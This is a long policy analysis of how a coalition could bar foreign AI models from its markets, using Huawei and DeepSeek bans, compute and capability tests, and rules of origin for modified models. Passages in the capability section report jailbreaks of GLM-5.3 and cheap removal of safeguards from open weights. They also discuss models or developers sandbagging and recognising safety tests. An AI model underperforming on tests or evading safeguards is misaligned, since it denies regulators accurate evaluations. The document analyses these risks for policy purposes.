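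Huawei's research spending never fell, and it rose by 46% between 2019 and 2025. In 2021 the company spent slightly more on research than the year before, even though it had lost more than a quarter of its revenue. In the first half of 2026 it raised research spending by another 25%, according to ICTbusiness' *Huawei Profit Drops 36 Percent in H1*. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, names that spending as one cause of the fall in profit, along with more expensive components. Much of the money goes into replacing American technology. Huawei now designs its own AI chips, and TelecomLead reports that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest AI developers, are testing them.

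The most discouraging finding for a coalition that wants to slow AI research abroad is that Huawei responded to losing customers and chips together by doing more research, some of it on the hardware the coalition would most want to control. Huawei could do this because China, which brought in 59% of its revenue in 2019 and 70% in 2025, kept buying. But the case is a poor test of whether closing markets can change a government's policy, because the governments that excluded Huawei weren't bargaining with China. They mostly wanted secure networks, and they offered China nothing it could sign to get the company back in, whereas a halt agreement would let a country regain access for its companies by signing.

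### From antennas to models

Few companies buy 5G network equipment. Germany needed agreements with three companies, and Britain addressed its legal order to 35 operators. An operator knows what equipment is on its masts, and an inspector can check it in person. A contract for a national network takes months to negotiate, and the rest of the industry can see that happening. The closest equivalents to these operators in AI are the big cloud hosts and app stores, but an AI ban would also have to reach businesses of every size and millions of people with phones.

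Some kinds of AI supply are easier to cut off than Huawei's equipment, because disconnecting an API doesn't require removing hardware from masts. A firm that has to switch to another model will need to test and adjust its software, which can take months if the model is deeply embedded, but that is still quicker than the seven years Britain gave its operators to remove Huawei's equipment.

Published model weights are much harder to remove from a market than network equipment. An antenna wears out and needs spare parts and updates from its maker, so a ban on new sales eventually clears the network. Anyone who has Larch's weights can keep copying them, and the copies need no upkeep. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which drew the same comparison with Huawei in 2026, adds that people can adapt and rename a model before building it into other products. A removal deadline has little effect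 if no one can identify the products that contain the model.

The advice on timing carries over best. Australia had little to remove because it acted before its operators had built anything. Congress acted eight years after a committee had warned about the equipment, and paid about $5 billion to remove it. A coalition could do as Britain did and stop new purchases first, then protect the most sensitive systems, then give everyone else a deadline several years away. That order would suit hosted AI services reasonably well, and would give businesses a reason not to build Larch into anything new while the rest of the ban is being negotiated.

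The allies could also buy 5G equipment from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea, so a country that gave up Huawei paid more and waited longer but still got its network. Middle powers that gave up both American and Chinese models would have no such alternative. They would also lack the support of the United States, which did most of the persuading against Huawei and whose chip rule led Britain to change its mind.

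## Which countries already keep out foreign AI, and how far do their bans reach?

Most governments that restrict foreign AI restrict only what their own officials use. Nearly all of these rules target DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and most businesses and private citizens can still use it. China, the main exception, requires AI services to register before they open to the public, and none of the leading American chatbots has done so.

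The table lists the rules from narrowest to widest. The last column gives an example of someone who could still lawfully use Larch if that row's rule applied to it.

| Reach | Example | Who has to comply | Who could still use Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government devices | Virginia, February 2025 | State employees, and anyone on a state network | The same employees at home, on their own phones |
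| Government systems and purchases | US federal order, published October 2026 | Civilian agencies and firms that sell to them | A company with no government customers |
| Critical infrastructure | Taiwan, January 2025 | Officials, state schools and companies, and operators of critical infrastructure | A bakery |
| The whole market | China, since August 2023 | Anyone offering generative AI to the public | A company that uses it only internally |

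### Bans for officials

The device bans came within weeks of DeepSeek's rise. In early February 2025, Australia told its departments to remove DeepSeek from all their systems, but exempted state-owned corporations such as the post office. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed similar bans that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also covers state networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Visitors to a state office there therefore can't use DeepSeek over the office wifi, but can still use it over a mobile connection.

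These governments were mainly worried about data. An official who pastes a draft contract into the DeepSeek app sends it to servers in China, where the intelligence services can demand access. Keeping the app off official devices removes most of that risk, so a government with this concern has little need to go further. India's finance ministry was also worried about confidential documents, and in January 2025 it told staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices.

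A few governments have acted against DeepSeek outside their own offices. Taiwan's ban also covers critical infrastructure. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from state administration in July 2025, and its cyber security agency issued a warning, which operators of important systems must take into account in their risk assessments. Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the general public's use of the app, but under data-protection law, which applies to companies from any country.

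### The American order of October 2026

The United States has the largest of the government bans. A 2018 law created a federal council that reviews suppliers and recommends which to exclude. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

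DHS used this power against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026 and published in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove their products at once or request an exception. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function.

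If the order named Larch, an agency would have to find out that its accounting package contained Larch and then give up the package. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking such third-party products as a major challenge and notes that the order does not cover private computers or personal use.

The order is also narrow because it covers only DeepSeek. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using a model from China's Alibaba, which the order doesn't cover, to help the public search proposed regulations.

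Several bills would widen the rule:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would bar federal agencies from using or buying models made by "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would also have to stop buying software that relies on such models. There would be limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
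- The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries from federal IT systems, according to its sponsor, John Moolenaar, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon prohibit models from ten named Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI. It would also cover many derivative models, and so go beyond section 1532 of the 2026 defence act.

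None of these bills had become law by mid-October, when Zhou (2026) reviewed the FIREWALL Act and the Senate bill in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Even if Congress passed them all, a company that sells nothing to the government could still use any Chinese model.

Purchasing rules can still affect private business indirectly. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and a software company that wants some of that money may drop Chinese models from all its products because maintaining a separate government version would cost more. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect on federal suppliers, defence contractors and regulated industries. Its size is hard to predict because the civilian order has been public for less than two months.

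### Why Washington did not close the whole market

American officials have considered going further several times. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, describes four measures that the administration weighed in 2025:

- **A supply-chain rule.** The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models. It had used such powers in 2024 to stop the Russian firm Kaspersky selling antivirus software to anyone in the country, so this was probably the closest Washington came to a market ban.
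- **The Entity List.** Commerce considered listing several Chinese AI developers, as it had listed Huawei. Axios' source expected this to cut off American access to their models in effect. But the list controls what American firms supply to a company, so it would discourage free downloads mostly by making firms nervous.
- **Liability for hosts.** An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. No cloud company can search hundreds of billions of numbers for a hidden flaw and be sure of the answer. Most would probably have stopped offering the models, and the government would have had its ban without writing one.
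- **A security advisory.** The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models but forbidden nothing.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four, according to Axios. Diplomacy was probably just as important for the Entity List. Drawing on Reuters reporting, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list in 2025, but the administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing.

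The debate revived in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, free for anyone to download, that came close to the best American ones. Some of the officials who had blocked the earlier plans had left by then. Within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese firms that copied American models on a large scale, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration defended open-weight models in the same week. The administration was preparing a case against theft, which would let it punish particular companies without restricting open-weight models, which many American businesses use.

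In August the White House settled on a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework is voluntary and explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November the administration was discussing a measure milder than any of the 2025 plans. It would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

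Disclosure would help a halt coalition because inspectors would know which companies use foreign models before any ban began.

Banning Chinese models is becoming more expensive as more companies build on them. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, were Chinese. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi, another Chinese model. Congress faced the same problem with Huawei because some rural carriers kept buying its equipment after 2012.

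### The case for a ban and the case against

Those who want tighter limits fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI. In a July letter quoted in Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*, Senator Tom Cotton asked for broader restrictions on government contractors' use of Chinese AI, stricter export controls, and more support for American AI. Others worry that the models contain backdoors or will help hackers. Airbnb and others defend their use of Chinese models by saying that the data never leaves American providers, but Moolenaar argues that risks remain even when an American company runs a model on its own servers. Running the model on American servers does address the fear that Beijing will read customers' messages, but a flaw hidden in the weights would remain.

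The hacking argument looked weaker after British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly behind other frontier models in cyber capabilities. But that finding covers only one model, and a successor could close the gap.

Opponents of a ban mostly talk about competition. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed an open letter in July defending open-weight models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini (2026) that Chinese models put useful pressure on prices and that a ban would set "an awful precedent". David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An Axios source claimed that every few months these developers or their allies propose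 a ban on open models.

Their public positions are the opposite. OpenAI signed the letter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not, but he called banning open models protectionist and ineffective, and said he cared more about chip exports, distillation and safety testing. Forlini notes that nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit pays for the models it builds on. Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, so Amodei's opposition is harder to explain by self-interest.

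Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that a ban on Chinese models could be nearly impossible to enforce because their weights can be downloaded. Hosted models are easier to control. In June, for example, the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns, according to Forlini.

Beijing has so far answered mainly with statements. When the DeepSeek order became public, the foreign ministry objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. The Chinese embassy responded similarly to the disclosure plan. In the state-run Global Times, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who expect restrictions to be unenforceable and to hurt American firms that benefit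 from cheap models. These responses are milder than the threats China made over Huawei, perhaps because the United States has so far threatened very little Chinese revenue, as federal agencies were never large customers.

### China's closed market

China objects to these measures, but its own system is far stricter. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Providers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes any general chatbot.

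The assessment largely tests the model's output. Technical guidance issued in February 2024 called for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. A provider building on another company's foundation model was to use a registered one, which ruled out a public chatbot built on an unregistered model downloaded from an American company. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

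China excludes American AI companies through several obstacles, though its rules do not bar them by name. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, and its 2023 rules let the regulator order technical measures against foreign services that don't comply. Apple also removed scores of chatbot apps from its Chinese store just before the rules took effect. It turned to Alibaba for the AI features of iPhones sold in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025.

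American developers also stay away by choice. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. Anthropic does not sell there either. This makes it impossible to tell how many Chinese customers these companies lose because of the rules alone.

China's system keeps foreign chatbots away from ordinary users much better than it keeps foreign capabilities away from Chinese laboratories. The rules exempt research and a company's internal use, so a Chinese firm may download an American open-weight model and run it for its own staff. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for their own chatbot. Chinese companies also get access to hosted models. American security agencies said in September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments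 of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024.

The register is the most useful part of the Chinese system for a halt coalition. Western bans list forbidden suppliers, so an inspector has to show that a product contains a forbidden model. China forbids unregistered public services, so an app store only has to check whether a service is on the register. A coalition could do the same without the censorship by asking for evidence of training compute and of where a model came from. It would need to check that evidence carefully, because a provider running Larch under another name could pass tests like China's, which examine a model's answers.

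## Should a ban turn on capability, training compute or country of origin?

A register needs a rule to decide which models may go on it. The rule could depend on who made a model, how much computing went into training it, or what it can do. Larch would fail all three tests, because its developer is in a non-member state, used thirty times the computing limit to train it, and produced a model more capable than any lawful one. Most models are harder to classify, and each test lets through some that another would stop.

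### Country of origin

Section 1532 of the US defence act for 2026 is an example of legislators trying to define foreign AI. It became law in December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 30 days to order "covered" AI off its systems. Contractors may not use covered AI in their work for the Pentagon. The term means any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, along with any "successor". It also includes AI from firms that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20%. The full text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

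Other Chinese developers come under a looser rule. The section defines a "covered AI company" as one that meets any of these conditions:

- It appears on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of firms with Chinese military ties.
- It is domiciled in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under the ownership, control or influence of a covered nation, without safeguards that the Pentagon accepts.

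If the Secretary of Defense finds that these companies pose a security risk, he has to consider excluding their AI, but he doesn't have to exclude it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both describe the section as a ban on AI from all four countries, which is broader than what Congress passed. The Secretary can also waive the ban case by case, for example for research, testing or critical missions.

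An official can apply a country-of-origin test without seeing the model, because the evidence comes from company registers, stock-exchange filings and government lists. A developer can't change its nationality by adjusting a few settings, but it can change its ownership. Suppose High-Flyer holds 60% of a fund that buys 30% of a start-up from an earlier investor. Multiplying the stakes gives 18%, which is under the limit, while counting the fund's holding in full gives 30%, which is over it. Section 1532 doesn't specify which method to use. Domicile is no simpler to determine. Tencent is headquartered in Shenzhen, but its parent company's legal seat is in the Cayman Islands and its largest shareholder is a Dutch investment company.

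A list of names also goes out of date quickly. Within seven months of the act, the most capable open-weight models came from Zhipu and Moonshot AI, and section 1532 names neither. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which is part of the Consolidated Screening List, so it counts as a covered company, but the Pentagon may choose not to act against it.

A coalition could avoid this by barring every developer based in a non-member state, however harmless its products. If the coalition also applied a 20% ownership test to all developers, the ban would catch a developer in a member state that trains only small, inspected models but has sold a quarter of its shares to investors from a non-member state. The ban would still miss a dangerous model that a firm in a member state had trained in secret.

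### Training compute

A compute test ignores the passport and asks how many operations went into training. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token of text, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes six operations. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

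6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who used all 671 billion by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much.

The table shows the same calculation for three models: GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026 with published figures; a small translation model that a firm in a non-member state might make; and a version of Larch with plausible numbers. It compares the results with the limits that Scher and colleagues propose and with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk".

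| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small translator | 100 million | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed | Below the line |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Below the line |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Below the line |
| Larch | 200 billion | 25 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Above the line |

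The "prohibited" entries assume that the training took place under the agreement. A developer above the EU's line may still sell its model, but must notify the Commission, test for serious risks and report incidents. Training above the MIRI line, which is ten times lower, is forbidden altogether. Scher and colleagues chose that line because they expect models of that size to be safe with today's methods and want some margin in case the methods improve.

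One advantage of a compute test is that it would easily admit the translator, which sixteen H100 chips could train in about six minutes, whereas an origin test would bar it. But a compute test also catches large models with narrow uses. ESM3, an American model for designing proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024, just over the MIRI line. A new model like it would need one of the draft's exceptions.

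Applying this test to a foreign model depends heavily on information from its developer. Outsiders can count the parameters in published weights, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on. For a model behind an API, they may know neither number. Inspectors would have access to the code, data and chips inside the coalition, but would have to rely on satellite images and intelligence reports for non-member states. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but a site of that size can perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, so inspectors would learn very little from its location about what its owner trained there.

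Even an honest count of training compute can understate a model's ability, because training methods improve. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match Larch with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three years. A single invention can be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft restricts research to limit such gains, but the restriction binds only members. Non-members' laboratories would keep improving their methods, so the limit would become outdated fastest for the models a market ban is meant to cover. The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs approval from the Executive Council, initially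 the United States and China.

Distillation makes training compute an even weaker basis for a ban. If the start-up that put a million questions to Larch received answers of 2,000 tokens each and used them to train an existing model with 8 billion parameters, the new training would take about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the draft requires approval. That figure excludes the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Larch.

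The six-times formula also leaves out most of what developers now do after the initial training. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 from June, so a count of initial training compute would be the same for both. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, attributes all the improvement to further training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The MIRI draft separately caps further training of models that predate the agreement at 10²³ FLOP, but this is also hard to check because most of the evidence is on the developer's own machines.

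### Capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They limit training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. That reason is weaker for a market ban, which applies to finished models that can be tested.

The closest existing example is the testing of several Chinese models in 2026 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was not deciding whether the models could be sold, but a coalition could use much the same procedure to decide market entry. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of the developer's scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran its own tests. One of these, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript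 in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, against 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for its Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

GLM-5.3 then closed much of the gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it in September to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In their own tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Once the weights are public, removing the safeguards entirely costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland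 Security Committee (2026).

To turn scores into a decision, a coalition would need a pass mark. CAISI's method, which it adapted from school testing, offers one way to set it. Each model gets an ability level θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) scored that model at 800 points and Opus 4.6 at 999, so DeepSeek's model would succeed about 24% of the time on a question that Opus 4.6 gets right half the time. The coalition could set the ceiling at the score of its best lawful model and refuse anything above it, but close cases would cause disputes. For example, GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, give or take 46, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score had a margin of 28 points, so their ranges overlap.

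A capability test would admit the translator and refuse Larch, wherever Larch was made. It would also refuse some useful products, because the skills that let a model attack a browser also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

The bigger worry is that tests may miss abilities, because a score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Zhipu. Results also depend on the choice of test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but on other tests it was only about level with Opus 4.5, a model three months older than Opus 4.6.

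Testers can do less when they don't control the model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out four days before the planned release of the weights, but the institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A regulator looking at the average would judge the model weak, even though a criminal can keep trying until an attack works.

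A market ban would also change developers' incentives in testing, because they currently want their models to look strong. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI, which used some tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, put it eight months behind. Under a capability ceiling, a developer near the limit would want its model to look weak, and keeping the questions secret would not stop the model from getting them wrong on purpose. A model may even do this without its developer's help. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' ability to recognise a test rose from almost nothing to near the American level within months. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it would need that ability to do so.

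A pass on a capability test also goes out of date. If GLM-5.2 had passed in July, a version of the same base model with far stronger hacking skills would still have appeared in August.

### Barred until inspected

The tests make errors for different reasons, which is an argument for using more than one. Suppose the compute test and the capability test each miss 30% of the models they should stop and wrongly stop 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated, a rule that bars any model failing either test would miss only 9% of the models it should stop, but would wrongly stop 19% of the harmless ones. In practice the errors would be partly related, because a determined developer could use both distillation to get a model past the compute test and deliberate underperformance to get it past the capability test.

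A model's country of origin is a sensible basis for assigning the burden of proof, though it is a poor guide to danger. The coalition could bar every model from a non-member state until its developer shows that the model meets the limits. Officials would not have to prove what happened in a foreign data centre, and a model would stay barred if its developer refused to open its records.

Inspection could work in stages:

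1. **Small models** get in on a declaration and a quick check of the file. To reach the draft's approval level of 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to train the 100-million-parameter translator on 17 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek-V3 saw. Hardly anyone would spend that much on so small a model, so its size is decent evidence of low compute.
2. **Larger models** need training records. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposes that developers save copies of the weights during training, so that an inspector can rerun a stretch and see whether it leads from one copy to the next. This can expose a false account of the training, but would not reveal that some of the data came from a bigger, undeclared model.
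3. **Models that pass on compute** then take the capability test, with inspectors holding the weights and allowed to train the model further, since that is what a buyer could do. A new version needs a new test.

Firms in member states already need approval for training above 10²² FLOP, so the rule would hold everyone to roughly the same standard, which may also make it easier to defend under trade law. It would close the gap that let Larch's smaller sibling model compete without an inspector on site.

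The obvious drawback, as with Aguirre's proposal to exclude companies for their conduct, is that governments would feel less pressure to join. That loss of pressure may be smaller than it looks. Only models under the limit could qualify, so frontier models would stay shut out. Inspectors also need a government's permission to enter its country's data centres, and a government that lets them in has accepted one of the harder parts of the treaty. Some governments would refuse, and their firms would be no better off than under a ban based only on origin.

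The speed of assessment is a more practical problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the release. A delay like that costs the developer of a hosted service some sales, but published weights spread in the meantime. Zhipu chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but CAISI had needed longer than that for GLM-5.2. The coalition can't make a foreign developer wait, so the presumption would have to bind cloud hosts and businesses inside the coalition from the day the weights appear.

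## When does a modified foreign model stop being foreign?

A presumption against foreign models is easy to apply to Larch but harder to apply to what people make from it. Suppose the insurer downloads Larch, trains it on its 50,000 old claims and sells the result to other insurers under the name Alder. A domestic company did the last of the training on domestic chips, but almost everything Alder can do came from abroad. Customs officials have long used rules of origin to classify similar mixtures, such as shirts, cars and software that pass through several countries on their way to a buyer.

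### How customs law assigns origin

Three tests are common:

- A product is wholly obtained in a country if everything in it comes from there, like wheat or coal.
- A product with foreign ingredients can count as coming from the last country where it went through a substantial transformation. American law asks whether the work produced a new article with a different "name, character, or use".
- Many trade agreements require a minimum share of value added, which officials calculate as (price − value of foreign materials) ÷ price. The South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, for example, generally asks for 40%.

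The United States applies the second test to software that its agencies buy. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) concerns a program that checks users' identities. Programmers in India wrote 80% of the code. American colleagues wrote the rest, fixed the bugs and compiled the code into instructions that a computer can run. The agency decided that compiling was the last substantial transformation, so the program was not a foreign product. It reached the same conclusion in 2013 about code written in China. According to The Government Contractor (2014), the agency's first two decisions on downloaded software also depended on where the developer compiled the code.

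Installing finished software is less likely to change a product's origin. Customs told a company that loading an operating system onto foreign-made laptops would not change their origin, according to National Law Review's *Downloading Operating System Does Not Substantially Transform Laptops*.

None of these rulings concerns model weights. Training is probably the closest equivalent to compiling, because it turns text and code into a file that a computer can run. If the last round of training decided the matter, Larch's developer could rent a few chips in a member state, do an hour of fine-tuning there and call the result domestic. Customs might not accept this, since it can also consider the resources used in design and development, and no single factor is decisive.

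### Three mixed models

Alder has a new name and a narrower use than Larch, so it might well count as a substantial transformation of Larch. Measured by compute, though, it is almost entirely foreign. If each claim is 1,000 tokens long, the insurer's training takes 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about an hour, and it is two millionths of the compute that went into Larch.

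A value-added test gives the opposite answer if officials go by price. The insurer paid nothing for Larch's weights, so the value of foreign materials is zero and Alder counts as 100% domestic. Customs law has fallback methods for goods that nobody paid for, including one that uses the cost of production. But the cost figures would have to come from Larch's developer, and customs authorities can't compel a company abroad to disclose its accounts.

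Merging two models by averaging their weights usually works only if both were trained from the same base, so a model that merges well with Larch is probably already a version of Larch. A true mixture of foreign and domestic work is more likely when firms in different countries have adapted the same older model. Suppose a firm in a member state trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and published it before the halt. A foreign laboratory then trained it for another 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what the MIRI draft would allow, and a second firm in the coalition averaged the result with its own lightly tuned version of the original. Two-thirds of the compute behind the merged model is domestic, but the other third is foreign training that the halt agreement was meant to prevent.

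In the third case, the start-up put a million questions to Larch and trained a small domestic model on the answers. This student model contains no foreign weights.

| Test | Alder (fine-tuned Larch) | Merged model | Student distilled from Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly obtained | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign, if Larch's answers count as an ingredient |
| Substantial transformation | Probably domestic | Probably domestic | Domestic |
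| At least half the value, by price | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic, unless the API fees were high |
| At least half the compute | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic |

The first test is too strict to be useful, because developers train on text from all over the world and hardly any language model would qualify as wholly domestic. The others let through most of what a coalition would want to stop. Only the compute test catches Alder, and none of the three catches the student.

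### The EU's one-third rule

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) address modified models for a different purpose. They set out when responsibility for a model under the AI Act passes from the original developer to a company that modifies it. As a rough criterion, the modifier becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it with 10²³ FLOP would occupy sixteen H100s for ten weeks, far longer than most companies would spend, and would add only 3% to the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects the number to grow.

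Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3 is below the systemic-risk line, so a company with no information about its training would face a threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Oddly, the same fine-tune of 10²³ FLOP would then make the company the provider. DeepSeek published its figures, so the fallback doesn't apply to V3, but it could apply to a model from a more secretive developer.

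A new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case it must meet the full set of obligations. The guidelines assign these duties, but a model that changes provider can still be as dangerous as before.

If a coalition used the one-third mark to decide whether a model is still foreign, the test would conflict with the coalition's own limits on training. The MIRI draft caps further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP, a third of 3 × 10²³, so nobody could lawfully turn a foreign model trained with more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP into a domestic one. The test would also give a company near the mark a reason to train its model more than it needed to, which a halt agreement should discourage.

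The Commission's annex on counting compute is more useful to a coalition. When a developer merges existing weights into a model or starts from them, the compute behind those weights counts towards the new model's total. Compute spent on training the "parent" in distillation does not count, although the compute a parent uses to write private training data does. For the start-up, Larch's million answers of 2,000 tokens each would add

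2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

because a model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. That is eight times the compute the start-up spent on training with the answers, but less than a thirty-thousandth of what it took to train Larch.

### The "derivative model" clause

Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill for 2027, would take a much stricter approach. It would extend the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek to ten more Chinese developers and to any model derived from their AI. A model would count as derivative if its weights, parameters or "training outputs" came "in whole or in material part" from another model, through fine-tuning, distillation, merging, compression or any other technique.

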